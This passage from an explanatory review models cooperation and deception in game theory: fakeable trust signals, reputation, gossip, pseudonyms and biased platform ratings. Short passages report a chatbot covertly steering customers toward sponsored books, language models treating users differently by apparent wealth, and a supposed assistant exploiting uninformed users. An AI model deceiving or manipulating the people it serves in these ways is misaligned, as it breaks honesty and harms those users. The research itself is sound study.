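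The case for deception is stronger in their version of the repeated donation game. The agent wants at least half the joint payoff, and the person insists on a minimum share. If b is 1.5 times c and the person insists on at least 40%, only about 0.01% of randomly chosen strategies that respond only to the previous round satisfy both. Disclosure usually makes suitable strategies even rarer, unless people become more tolerant of unfairness or cooperation with a known machine is more productive.

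Cimpeanu and Stewart conclude that deception tends to make it easier to encourage cooperation in this game. But they measure this by the chance of finding a suitable strategy at random, and a designer who understands the game has better ways to search. The result doesn't show that deception starts or sustains cooperation. The method also doesn't ensure fairness, because an owner could design hidden agents to reward whatever behaviour suited the owner.

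### Algorithms with a hidden record

Opacity can benefit customers even when nobody deceives them. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, studied a firm that uses a simple learning algorithm to deal with a series of customers. The algorithm usually chooses the action that has earned the most in similar conditions, but occasionally tries one at random. Customers can see its past actions and profits and the current market conditions if it is transparent, but none of these if it is opaque. Either way, they know how the algorithm works and receive a sign of its latest action before they respond.

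In Waizmann's example, a customer with a faulty product can ask for a repair or return it, and the retailer can provide good or poor service. Market conditions vary. Sometimes good service is always more profitable, sometimes poor service is, and sometimes the payoffs are as follows, with the retailer's first:

| | Customer asks for repair | Customer returns product |
|---|---|---|
| **Good service** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
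| **Poor service** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The algorithm and its customers both prefer good service with a repair to poor service with a return, but a transparent algorithm can get stuck with the worse outcome. Suppose that poor service has earned more so far and that the algorithm tries a random action 1% of the time, so it provides good service only 0.5% of the time. Even when customers receive a sign of good service that is 99% reliable, the chance that the service is good is only about 33%. They need more than 50% to prefer a repair, so they return the product. The algorithm therefore earns 0 whenever it tries good service and 1 from poor service, and it never learns that good service could earn more.

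With an opaque algorithm, customers do not know the market conditions. If the three kinds of conditions are equally likely, customers expect good service at least about a third of the time, because it is sometimes the algorithm's most profitable choice whatever customers do. When they see the same sign as before, they now infer a 98% chance of good service, so they ask for a repair. The algorithm earns nearly 2 from good service and learns to provide it. The customer's payoff rises from 1 to nearly 3.

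Customers in the model benefit on average from this concealment even though they know that the algorithm's record is hidden. Each of them would still prefer to see the record, because it would help them make a better choice. But that choice would also affect what the algorithm learns and can leave later customers worse off.

The firm gains more reliably than its customers. Waizmann proves that, as the signs of the algorithm's actions become nearly perfect, the firm earns at least as much in the long run with an opaque algorithm as with a transparent one. This requires conditions like those in the example, where each action is sometimes the most profitable whatever customers do. Customers gain only if the behaviour the firm would most like to commit to is also good for them.

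This is true in Waizmann's example of a site that recommends products. The site earns a fixed commission on each sale, and customers buy only products that are worth the price, so the site does best by recommending those. If two products are both worth buying but one pays a higher commission, customers will buy either one. The algorithm then learns to recommend the one that pays more, and hiding its record makes no difference.

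The advantage of opacity also depends on how simple the algorithm is. It learns from past profits but does not anticipate that customers will respond to its record. Waizmann shows that when customers can see the record, a firm that plans ahead can earn at least as much as the algorithm. Such a firm takes into account that customers can punish it for poor service.

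## Whether signs of trustworthiness can be faked

In the models described so far, the modeller decides whether a defector can pass for a cooperator. Nothing about a program is hidden from a partner that reads its code, whereas McNally and Jackson assumed that a deceiver's disguise works with probability q. Economists have also studied what happens when both the signs of a cooperative disposition and the ability to fake them evolve.

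### Signs that nobody can fake

The economist Robert Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that blushing during a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people who are known to blush have a great advantage when others must decide whom to trust. Frank was writing about situations where people gain by binding themselves to do something they will later not want to do, such as returning a favour they have already received. A conscience can bind them in this way, and a blush lets others see that they have one.

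Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, point out that commitment can work without repeated meetings or related partners. Acting unselfishly lowers a person's payoff, but being committed to it can raise the payoff by changing how others behave. This works only if others know who is committed. The commitment need not benefit anyone else. In the ultimatum game, a player known to reject low offers gets a larger share of a fixed sum.

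If everyone could read signs of trustworthiness without effort, cooperators would deal only with each other and defectors would die out. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument, compares this to defectors being born with a letter D on their foreheads. Defectors survive because investigating everyone's character takes a lot of effort, so cooperators don't always do it.

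The donation game shows how many defectors can survive. Suppose a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 2, and can give up another ε = 0.5 to find out whether potential partners are cooperators. If it checks, it always finds another cooperator and earns 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it doesn't check, it earns 2x − 1 on average, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. These payoffs are equal when x is 75%, which leaves 25% defectors.

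When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, every cooperator does better by looking. Defectors then find no one to exploit and earn nothing, so the share of cooperators grows. Above 75%, cooperators do better by not looking, and defectors spread because they earn 1 more than cooperators. The population settles at three-quarters cooperators and stays there if two-thirds of them look. A quarter of the time, a defector then meets a cooperator who isn't looking, so defectors earn 0.5 on average, the same as everyone else.

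In general, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − ε/b. It is 95% when a look costs 0.1 and falls toward 50% as the cost approaches 1. Above 1, looking costs more than mutual cooperation is worth, so cooperation disappears.

This mix depends on a sign that defectors can't fake and that cooperators must give up some payoff to check. If some defectors can fake it, a cooperator who checks avoids only the others, so checking is less useful. With these payoffs, once more than 36% of defectors can fake the sign, a check that lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5 is never worthwhile, whatever the share of cooperators. Cooperation then disappears, even if most defectors still can't fake the sign.

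Defectors also have a strong incentive to learn to fake signs of trustworthiness. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes Frank's later argument that people should invest more in scrutiny when cheats do them more harm. By the same reasoning, cheats should invest more in manipulation when they gain more from cheating. In the donation game, a cooperator who is fooled loses c by helping someone it would otherwise have refused to help, and the deceiver gains the larger amount b.

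### Preferences that others can see

Frank's idea became part of a wider literature on the evolution of preferences. In these models, people act on their preferences, even when doing so doesn't benefit them materially. Material payoffs then determine which preferences spread. A taste for cooperation can therefore spread if others can see it and treat its owner better.

In 2007, the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how outcomes depend on whether people see each other's preferences. If people always see them, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in the donation game means mutual cooperation. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, and every strict Nash equilibrium, in which a player who alone changes action does worse, is stable. In the donation game, that means mutual defection. For outcomes in which nobody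 chooses at random, the same restrictions hold when people almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. But an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable if there is any chance that preferences are seen.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium of this kind. Suppose everyone defects, and each player has a 1% chance of seeing its partner's preferences. A few newcomers arrive who are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. They cooperate when they see that their partner is one of them, and otherwise defect. When two newcomers meet, each helps the other 1% of the time, so each earns 0.01 on average. They defect against everyone else, so they earn 0 in those encounters and can't be exploited. The original defectors always earn 0, so the newcomers have a slight advantage and spread.

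The programs studied by Duclaux and colleagues usually ended in mutual defection when transparency was low, because they waited to cooperate until they were fairly sure of their opponent. The newcomers here rarely see their partner, but when they do, they see it perfectly and can cooperate without risk.

A small chance of being seen doesn't make cooperation stable, however. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, found that in games like the prisoner's dilemma, nothing is stable unless that chance is exactly 0 or 1:

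| Chance of seeing a partner's preferences | What is stable in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mutual defection |
| Between 0 and 1 | Nothing |
| 1 | Mutual cooperation, if deception is expensive enough |

Cooperation is hard to sustain partly because cooperators have to be extremely strict, even when they see everything. Suppose they help anyone who is more likely than not to cooperate. A newcomer who defects 40% of the time then always gets help and earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, while everyone else earns 1. In the stable population that Heller and Mohlin construct, people cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate but prefer to defect against anyone who might not.

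People who sometimes see nothing about a stranger can't rule out all defection. They know that the stranger could be one of a few newcomers who defect, so if they tolerated no defection, they would stop cooperating with strangers altogether. But if they tolerate some, a newcomer can defect just rarely enough to stay within that limit.

Heller and Mohlin's definition of stability is also demanding. The existing population must do at least as well as any small group of newcomers, however the two groups come to treat each other. A population can fail this test and still cooperate most of the time. Heller and Mohlin suggest studying such cases with weaker definitions of stability or by following how the population changes over time.

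### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya treated the chance that others can see an agent's preferences as fixed. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson objected that the signals people give off also evolve, and that mimicry is common among animals. Heller and Mohlin responded with a model in which the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences.

In their model, each player has both preferences and a level of skill at deception. The lowest level doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and each higher level reduces it more. Players meet at random, and a player can deceive only someone less skilled. For a given level, d is the reduction in payoff, and q is the chance that a player at that level deceives someone at the lowest level.

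A successful deceiver knows its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then does whatever it prefers given that belief. If the deception fails, or if the two players are equally skilled, each sees the other's preferences perfectly, and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

Heller and Mohlin's main result is that only efficient outcomes can be stable, however effective deception is and however little the skill it requires lowers a player's payoff. They proved this for games without ties, in which different combinations of actions always give different payoffs and different totals. The donation game meets this condition, so in its only possible stable state everyone cooperates. Everyone also has the lowest level of skill in that state, because an unused ability would only lower a player's payoff.

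To see why nothing else is stable, suppose the most skilled players defect against each other. Newcomers with the same skill could treat everyone else exactly as those players do but cooperate among themselves, so they would earn more and spread. Game theorists call this the "secret handshake", and it works here because equally skilled players never deceive each other.

Groups that cooperate internally but not with each other are unstable too. If one group makes up 51% of the population and the other 49%, members of the larger group meet a cooperative partner slightly more often. They earn 0.51 on average, compared with 0.49 in the smaller group, so the larger group keeps growing.

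This rules out the kind of stable mixture that McNally and Jackson found, in which half the population deceives the other half. The deceivers in that mixture never help each other, so in Heller and Mohlin's model, deceivers who recognised and helped their own kind could replace them.

### The condition for stable cooperation

Although mutual cooperation is the only possible stable state, it isn't always stable. Consider a deceiver among cooperators at the lowest level of skill. When its deception succeeds, it defects and earns b. When it fails, the deceiver knows that it has failed and can cooperate instead, earning b − c. Its average payoff is therefore

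q·b + (1 − q)(b − c) − d = b − c + qc − d

A cooperator earns b − c, so deceivers have no advantage if d is at least qc. Cooperation is stable if and only if this is true at every level of skill:

c ≤ d/q

The left side is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The ratio d/q is the cost of skill per successful deception, and Heller and Mohlin call its lowest value across all levels the *effective cost of deception*.

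Suppose, for example, that b = 2, c = 1 and players can choose among three levels above the lowest:

| Skill at deception | Cost, d | Success rate, q | d/q | Deceiver's payoff among cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Expert | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Cooperators earn 1, so moderately skilled deceivers can invade, but slightly skilled and expert ones can't. The effective cost of deception is 0.75, which is less than the 1 that a player saves by defecting. Cooperation would be stable only if the cost of moderate skill rose to at least 0.8. Raising the cost of expert deception wouldn't help.

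Signs of trustworthiness can therefore support cooperation even if defectors can fake them, provided that each successful fake lowers a defector's payoff by more than defecting raises it. The benefit b does not affect this condition, because a deceiver receives the same help from its victim as an honest partner would.

When deception takes too little effort, the model has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when players with different levels of skill coexist and cooperate less. Szolnoki and Perc's simulations produce similar cycles, although their players interact only with their neighbours.

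### What happens when a deception fails

Heller and Mohlin's result depends on the assumption that when deception fails, both players see each other's preferences perfectly. If there is any chance that they see nothing in these meetings, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much effort deception takes. Stable outcomes must still be efficient, but the condition c ≤ d/q no longer applies, because it depends on players being fooled either completely or not at all.

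Other assumptions seem to matter less. Heller and Mohlin report that their results hold qualitatively if less skilled players have a small chance of deceiving more skilled ones. They also assume that deception is very powerful, but they conjecture that the stable states would remain stable if it were weaker.

Deceivers have part of that power because their victims never learn from earlier deceptions. Heller and Mohlin justify this by supposing that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears enough similar stories to judge how reliable they are. McNally and Jackson instead consider the possibility that cooperators see through disguises more often as deceivers become more common.

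Heller and Mohlin also studied players whose preferences depend on the kind of player they face. Cooperators can then develop skill themselves, which makes them harder to deceive. Mutual cooperation can be stable if everyone has the same level of skill, players give up less payoff to acquire it than the b − c that cooperation yields, and they would in effect have to give up more than c to deceive someone so skilled. Nobody gains by going without the skill, because the others can refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks it.

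Allowing such preferences also weakens the link between stability and efficiency. If each increase in skill makes deception easy enough while reducing fitness only slightly, an outcome in which everyone takes the same action can be stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium. This rules out stable mutual cooperation in the donation game. Almost any outcome can be stable if players can reach some level of skill without losing too much fitness, and deceiving players at that level would reduce the deceiver's fitness enough.

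### Fear of giving oneself away

Deception may also fail because people overestimate how easily others can read them. Capraro and Halpern modelled *translucent* players, who believe that a partner may notice a planned defection. These players cooperate if m · y · b > c, where m is the player's estimate of the chance of being noticed and y is the chance that the partner otherwise cooperates.

Suppose the partner is certain to cooperate unless it notices and the player's estimate is correct, so m = 1 − q. Cooperating is then better if (1 − q)b > c. In McNally and Jackson's model, the same condition keeps deceivers out if disguise is free and cooperators never help open defectors.

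Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They argue that people form this belief in everyday life, where others often can detect deception, and carry it into anonymous experiments, where nobody can. If so, overestimating the detection rate can sustain cooperation that the true rate would not. Someone without this illusion would earn more by defecting, so evolution would preserve the illusion only if others really do detect deception often enough in the rest of people's lives.

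Their model helps explain why people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiment defected more often when they knew their partner's choice (90%) than when they didn't (63%). A translucent player has no reason to cooperate once the partner's choice is fixed, because the partner can no longer react to a change of mind.

The model also predicts more cooperation in larger groups, because more people may notice a planned defection and withhold their own contributions. Suppose each person contributes to a shared pot and every member gets back half of each contribution. In a group of three, m · y has to exceed 50% for a contribution to be worthwhile, but in a group of eleven, it only has to exceed 10%. The prediction assumes that each member is just as likely to notice a planned defection in a large group as in a small one, which is doubtful in the settings Pai and colleagues studied, where people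 see only a noisy total.

Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that other explanations fit the same experiments. For example, a model in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off also accounts for the patterns they examined in social dilemmas. Nobody had measured m when they wrote, and they suggest testing whether people believe that others can read them.

### Measuring the cost of deception

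These models give different answers partly because they make different assumptions about how much deception reduces a deceiver's payoff. In Frank's model, defectors cannot acquire the sign at all. Heller and Mohlin note that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model in effect assumes an arbitrarily large loss. McNally and Jackson's model and Heller and Mohlin's both assume a finite loss, but they differ on what happens to a deceiver whose disguise fails.

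McNally and Jackson's deceiver never helps anyone, so when cooperators see through it, it loses the whole benefit b. Heller and Mohlin's deceiver can switch to cooperating and loses only the chance to save c. With b = 2 and c = 1, and assuming that cooperators never help open defectors by mistake, the disguise must cost at least this much to keep deceivers out:

| Success rate, q | Deceiver always defects | Deceiver cooperates when its disguise fails |
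|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When a disguise works only half the time, a deceiver that always defects cannot invade, even if the disguise does not reduce its payoff. A deceiver that can tell when its disguise has failed can invade unless the disguise reduces its payoff by at least half of what defection saves. To predict whether deceivers can invade, a researcher would therefore need to know both how often people detect deception and whether deceivers realise they have been detected in time to change what they do.

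The cost d is harder to observe than the success rate. Heller and Mohlin interpret it in two ways. In biological evolution, it could be the energy needed to maintain a larger brain, though McNally and Jackson's primate data give little support to brain size as a measure. When people learn from each other, d could instead be what they lose by practising deception and neglecting other skills. An experiment could measure this loss by training one group to pass for cooperators while another spends the same time practising other tasks, then comparing how well both groups perform those tasks.

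The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives rough evidence about artificial agents. When the chatbot had to hide its intent, the seller's gain in sponsored sales above chance fell by about half.

If those extra sales represent what the seller gains by defecting, d is about half of c. Under Heller and Mohlin's condition, a d of that size deters deception only if the disguise fails at least half the time. The experiment doesn't show how often the disguise would fail against customers who had a reason to look for it. The seller also had little reason to pay for a disguise, because customers couldn't punish the seller and few noticed any bias even when the chatbot had no instructions to hide it.

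## Whether reputation keeps hidden agents honest

A seller that deceives a customer may never meet that customer again, but its next customers may have heard about the deception. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation, in which people help those they know have helped others. Reputation lets each customer learn from other people's dealings with an agent.

### How well known a record has to be

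Suppose that players never meet the same partner twice and that conditional cooperators help everyone except partners they know to be defectors. Let k be the chance that a player knows its partner's record. In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone helps and each player earns b − c. A lone defector saves c but gets help only from partners who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − k)b. Cooperating is better if b − c > (1 − k)b, which simplifies to

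k > c/b

When c = 1, more than half of a defector's partners have to know its record if b = 2, but a little over 10% is enough if b = 10. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* notes that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, under which animals help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

These rates are far higher than the roughly 2% that was enough in a 50-round relationship, because each partner who knows the record withholds help only once.

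The condition protects cooperation that already exists. Cooperation is harder to start, because conditional cooperators lose c whenever they help a defector they don't recognise. With b = 2 and c = 1, conditional cooperators can spread among defectors only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population when k is 60%, or more than 11% when k is 90%.

### What counts as a bad act

This calculation assumes that players can refuse to help a defector without harming their own reputation. If observers record every refusal as bad, people who punish defectors soon look like defectors themselves. Four rules for judging a player deal with this differently:

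| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

More complex rules also depend on the reputation of the player who acts. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through such rules and found eight, now known as the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation. They include simple standing and stern judging. As Murase and Hilbe explain in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, populations that follow one of the eight cooperate almost fully when errors are rare, and anyone who departs from the rule does worse.

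Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that opacity affects the people who judge as well as those who decide whom to help. An observer who doesn't know the recipient's record can't tell whether a refusal to help was justified or selfish.

### When people disagree about who is good

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues instead let each player keep a private record of the others in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). Each player saw 90% of the other players' interactions and misread 5% of what it saw. In populations of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1, each of the eight rules competed with the strategies of always cooperating and always defecting.

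The simple condition only requires k to exceed 20% at these payoffs. Yet constant defection dominated against four of the rules, including simple standing and stern judging. Constant defectors coexisted with players who followed a fifth rule, "judging", but those players never helped anyone. Two more rules reached moderate shares, and only "consistent standing" became the population's usual strategy. When the researchers varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of interactions that players saw, cooperation typically stayed below 70% even with the three more successful rules.

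Under stern judging, a small error can spread. Suppose all players consider each other good, except that player 1 has misread one of player 2's actions and now considers player 2 bad. Player 1 refuses to help player 2. The others see a refusal to help a good player, so they consider player 1 bad and refuse to help in turn. Anyone who missed player 1's refusal still considers player 1 good, and so judges those who refuse to help player 1 as bad. Each disagreement about one player creates a disagreement about another, until opinions are no more accurate than random guesses.

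In the thesis that includes this study, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid (2021) calculates what happens after a single disagreement if nobody makes another mistake. Only four of the eight rules are certain to restore everyone's good reputation. Each disagreement leads to one further defection on average under stern judging and judging, but usually to none under four other rules.

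At the same error rate, constant defectors can invade even consistent standing when b is below about 1.5, and unconditional cooperators can invade it when b is above about 5. Between those values, it is vulnerable to a slightly different rule that condemns a good player for refusing to help a bad one.

### Bringing opinions back together

A little forgiveness helps tit-for-tat players recover from mistakes, but Schmid found that it doesn't let the leading eight strategies sustain cooperation when records are private and noisy. Graded scores work better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023), Schmid, Hilbe and two colleagues let players keep a score for each person and treat anyone above a threshold as good. One misread act lowers a person's score by a step but often doesn't change whether they count as good.

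| Rule | Private records of good or bad | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L7 | Moderate shares | Over 80% of the population |
| L2 (consistent standing) | The most common state | Over 80% |
| L3 to L6 (including simple standing and stern judging) | Constant defection dominates | Constant defection still dominates |
| L8 (judging) | Coexists with defectors, without cooperation | Almost 70% |

Graded scores therefore help only some rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* lets both reputations and the amount of help vary continuously. In that model, incomplete information mainly affects how quickly opinions settle. Cooperation needs a higher ratio of b to c if people react weakly to new information, either in their opinions or in how much they help.

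A more direct remedy is a shared institution that announces a single verdict on each player. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin study such institutions in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021), using donation games among unconditional cooperators, defectors and players who help only those in good standing.

Suppose everyone follows stern judging and relies on the institution's verdicts, 5% of which are wrong. Each player then has a good reputation 95% of the time, so players help in about 95% of encounters. An error deprives one player of help until its next act, but it doesn't spread, because everyone shares the same verdict. With private records, opinions under stern judging become random and players help only about half the time. The shared verdict works only if the institution is honest and someone pays for it.

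Gossip can align opinions without an institution. In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), Hilbe's team reported early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. People also act on gossip when they can't observe others directly. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which participants based their decisions on third-party reports, even when these were noisy. It also describes a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which self-interested language-model agents played repeated donation games and wrote free-form gossip about each other. Cooperation lasted when each agent read the others' messages before deciding.

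### False praise and false blame

Errors are accidental, but people can also lie about themselves or others. Suppose that false praise hides a defector's record with probability q, even from partners who look it up. Only a share k(1 − q) of its partners then refuse to help, so the condition for cooperation becomes

k(1 − q) > c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, if false praise works 30% of the time (q = 0.3), agents must look up more than 71% of records (k) to sustain cooperation, compared with 50% without false praise. At q = 0.5, cooperation fails even if everyone looks up every record. With b = 10, cooperation can survive false praise that works up to 90% of the time.

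False blame does less damage than false praise in this calculation. If 30% of cooperators have an undeserved bad record and b = 2, k has to exceed 59%. Cooperators miss out on some help, but they also give up nothing to help one another in those encounters, whereas a falsely praised defector keeps the whole benefit b.

The calculation holds the amount of lying fixed. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (2016) let players who deliberately misinform others spread through the population, and cooperation disappeared in almost all simulations. It disappeared in every run with stern judging, but in some runs with shunning, simple standing and scoring it was still above 5% after 10,000 generations.

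Shunning delayed the collapse longest when b was low. Simple standing did as badly as stern judging at low b, but at high b it delayed the collapse at least as long as shunning. Stern judging may do badly because a falsely accused player loses help, and anyone who helps that player also gets a bad reputation. Under simple standing, helping never harms a player's reputation. Under shunning, a defector can't earn a good reputation by refusing to help people whom others have slandered. None of these rules solves the underlying problem that players in the model gain nothing by being honest about others.

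Experiments with people show that the effect of gossip depends on the gossiper's motives. *Nasty and Noble Notes* (2023) gave some participants a financial stake in the person they gossiped about. They could earn €6 instead of nothing by falsely reporting that this person had cooperated, if the report persuaded the listener to cooperate. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022) compared the effects of different motives, and its title states the main result. Many earlier experiments compared gossip with no reputation system at all, so they couldn't separate the effect of gossip from that of reputation.

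*Gossip and reputation in everyday life* examines two cues listeners may use to judge a report: whether several independent sources agree, and whether the speaker competes with the person being discussed. By similar reasoning, listeners should give little weight to what agents say about themselves. But speakers can hide their interests by attributing a claim to someone else, and several reports that "people say" something may all come from one liar. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes a study across several languages in which people were more likely to present information as second-hand when it was false.

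### Starting again under a new name

A defector that can abandon its record doesn't need to falsify it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this in a large population where players meet at random and everyone can see the full history of every name. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

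If players can't change names, they can cooperate with everyone except those who defected without good reason in the previous round. This keeps cooperation almost complete even when players make occasional mistakes. If players can change names at will, a player can defect, take a new name and be treated like any newcomer.

In theory, a population could prevent this by agreeing to defect forever once anyone defects. But in a large population, a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

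The workable solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them. When α is small, established players need to defect against newcomers about half the time. A cheat gains 1 by defecting, but then has about a 50% chance of losing 2 in its first meeting under a new name, so on average it gains nothing by changing names.

Honest newcomers pay the same dues because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. As mistakes become rare, the average payoff approaches

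1 − α/(2 − α)

If players could not change names, the payoff would approach 1. When they can, it is 0.99 if players stay for 50 rounds on average and 0.89 if they stay for five. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better, provided that α is below 0.3. Cooperation can therefore be widespread even when names are easy to change, but newcomers bear the loss in payoff, which grows with turnover.

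In practice, dues take many forms. On the auction site eBay, sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. In an online support group for parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived members for months. Parents then agreed to let a coordinator verify who they were, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

An entry fee can replace dues, but a fee that deters rich cheats may exclude poorer people. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the certificate without seeing the name on it. Nobody can then connect the name to the person, but a cheat who abandons that name can't get a certificate for another. In their model this restores nearly full cooperation, as long as people don't borrow someone else's identity to get a second certificate.

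### How many investors have to be informed

Reputation can also protect people who know nothing about their partner. In the trust game, an investor can keep one unit or hand it to a trustee. If the investor hands it over, the unit grows to b, and the trustee returns a fraction r of that amount. The investor gains only if r is above 1/b.

Michael Manapat, Martin Nowak and David Rand studied what happens when investors sometimes know r in advance. Suppose each investor knows it with probability k and invests if the return is good enough, while uninformed investors always trust. A trustee who returns just enough to satisfy informed investors keeps b − 1 each time. One who returns nothing keeps b, but only from uninformed investors, so it averages (1 − k)b. Being trustworthy is better if

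k > 1/b

This is the same condition as for indirect reciprocity with c = 1. If b = 3, a third of investors have to be informed, and they protect the other two-thirds.

Simulations give a similar figure. Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, reproduced the earlier model with 500 investors, 500 trustees and b = 3. When each investor met only one trustee at a time, trust began to fail once k dropped below 30%. When investors had more trustees to choose from, trust held with less information.

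In ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), one of the original researchers explains that trust and trustworthiness are stable when information is plentiful. At intermediate levels of information, the population cycles. Trustees become trustworthy, investors start to trust them, trustees exploit the investors, and investors become wary again. Average behaviour can look steady while individuals keep changing.

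Trustworthy trustees need not be generous. In Rauwolf and Bryson's simulations, when investors could not choose their partners, trustees returned barely more than a third of the tripled investment, so investors got back little more than they put in. Investors can press for more by rejecting a low but profitable offer and trying an unknown trustee instead. Rauwolf and Bryson found that this benefits investors only if they are willing to trust strangers and their information is incomplete.

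The protection for uninformed investors depends on the assumption that each trustee returns the same fraction to everyone. A trustee who could recognise informed investors would treat them well and exploit the rest. Language models in Wu and colleagues' tests treated users differently depending on how rich they seemed, so an assistant could plausibly also treat users differently depending on how well informed they seem.

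### Biased ratings on platforms

Online platforms use reputation systems on a large scale, but their ratings can reflect users' prejudices. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) modelled a platform with 20 service providers from a dominant group and 20 from a marginalised one. Each provider chooses high or low effort. A job pays b = 1.2 and high effort costs c = 1, so a high-effort provider keeps 0.2 per job and a low-effort provider keeps 1.2. Users rate each job good or bad, and each new rating replaces the previous one. The bias is the chance that users give a high-effort marginalised provider a bad rating.

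These margins make cooperation difficult, because hard work pays only if a hard-working provider wins more than six times as many jobs as a lazy one. If the bias is 30%, marginalised providers who work hard have a good rating only 70% of the time, so a good rating has to bring them over eight times as many jobs as a bad one for hard work to pay. At a bias of 50%, it has to bring over 11 times as many. Bias therefore weakens the incentive to cooperate as well as reducing earnings.

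The platform controls this incentive through its search results. When neither the platform nor its users took ratings into account, nobody worked hard. With ten results per search and a bias of 30%, reserving five places for providers with good ratings made the dominant group mostly hard-working but left the marginalised group mostly lazy. Reserving all ten made both groups work hard. Someone observing the platform with five reserved places might conclude that marginalised providers are less conscientious, although the two groups differ only in how users rate them.

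Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average earnings of the worse-off group divided by those of the better-off group. Reserving more places for providers with good ratings always improved users' chances of getting a hard-working provider. But beyond a certain point it made the platform less fair, because hard-working marginalised providers with undeserved bad ratings had fewer places left. A platform that ignored group membership had to choose between fairness and improving users' chances of getting a hard-working provider.

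The conflict largely disappeared when the platform reserved some places in its search results for well-rated marginalised providers. With 20 results per search and users who paid close attention to ratings, the fairest number of reserved places was three at a bias of 15% and nine at 50%. Users lost almost nothing, since reserving places changed which providers appeared but not how many of them worked hard. The exception was a platform with little bias that reserved very many places. Providers from the dominant group then appeared almost as often when they were lazy as when they worked hard, so they had little reason to work hard.

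Platforms may not know how biased their users are. When the true bias was 35%, a platform that knew only that the bias lay within a range 70 percentage points wide still did better by reserving places than by ignoring the problem, even in the worst case. The model assumes that users can't see which group a provider belongs to when they choose, but Smit and Santos acknowledge that users often can.

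### Harm that leaves no record

In Smit and Santos's model, a lazy provider always gets a bad rating, but real customers are more lenient. Chica, Chiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Evolutionary Game Model with Punishment and Protection to Promote Trust*, note that ratings on most sharing platforms are heavily skewed towards high scores. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when sellers deserved it, apparently because many users feared getting it in return.

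Customers also have to notice the harm. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. If a rating reflected only the latest customer's experience, such a chatbot would have a bad rating at most about 22% of the time. That is too little to deter it when b = 2, because k has to exceed 50%, but it could be enough when b = 10.

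Longer records make deceivers easier to detect. If ten customers each have a 22.3% chance of noticing and reporting the bias, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them does. But if customers wrongly complain about 2% of honest transactions, 18% of honest assistants would also have at least one complaint after ten customers. A platform can reduce these false alarms by requiring several complaints before it acts, but that also makes it easier for a deceiver to avoid a bad record.

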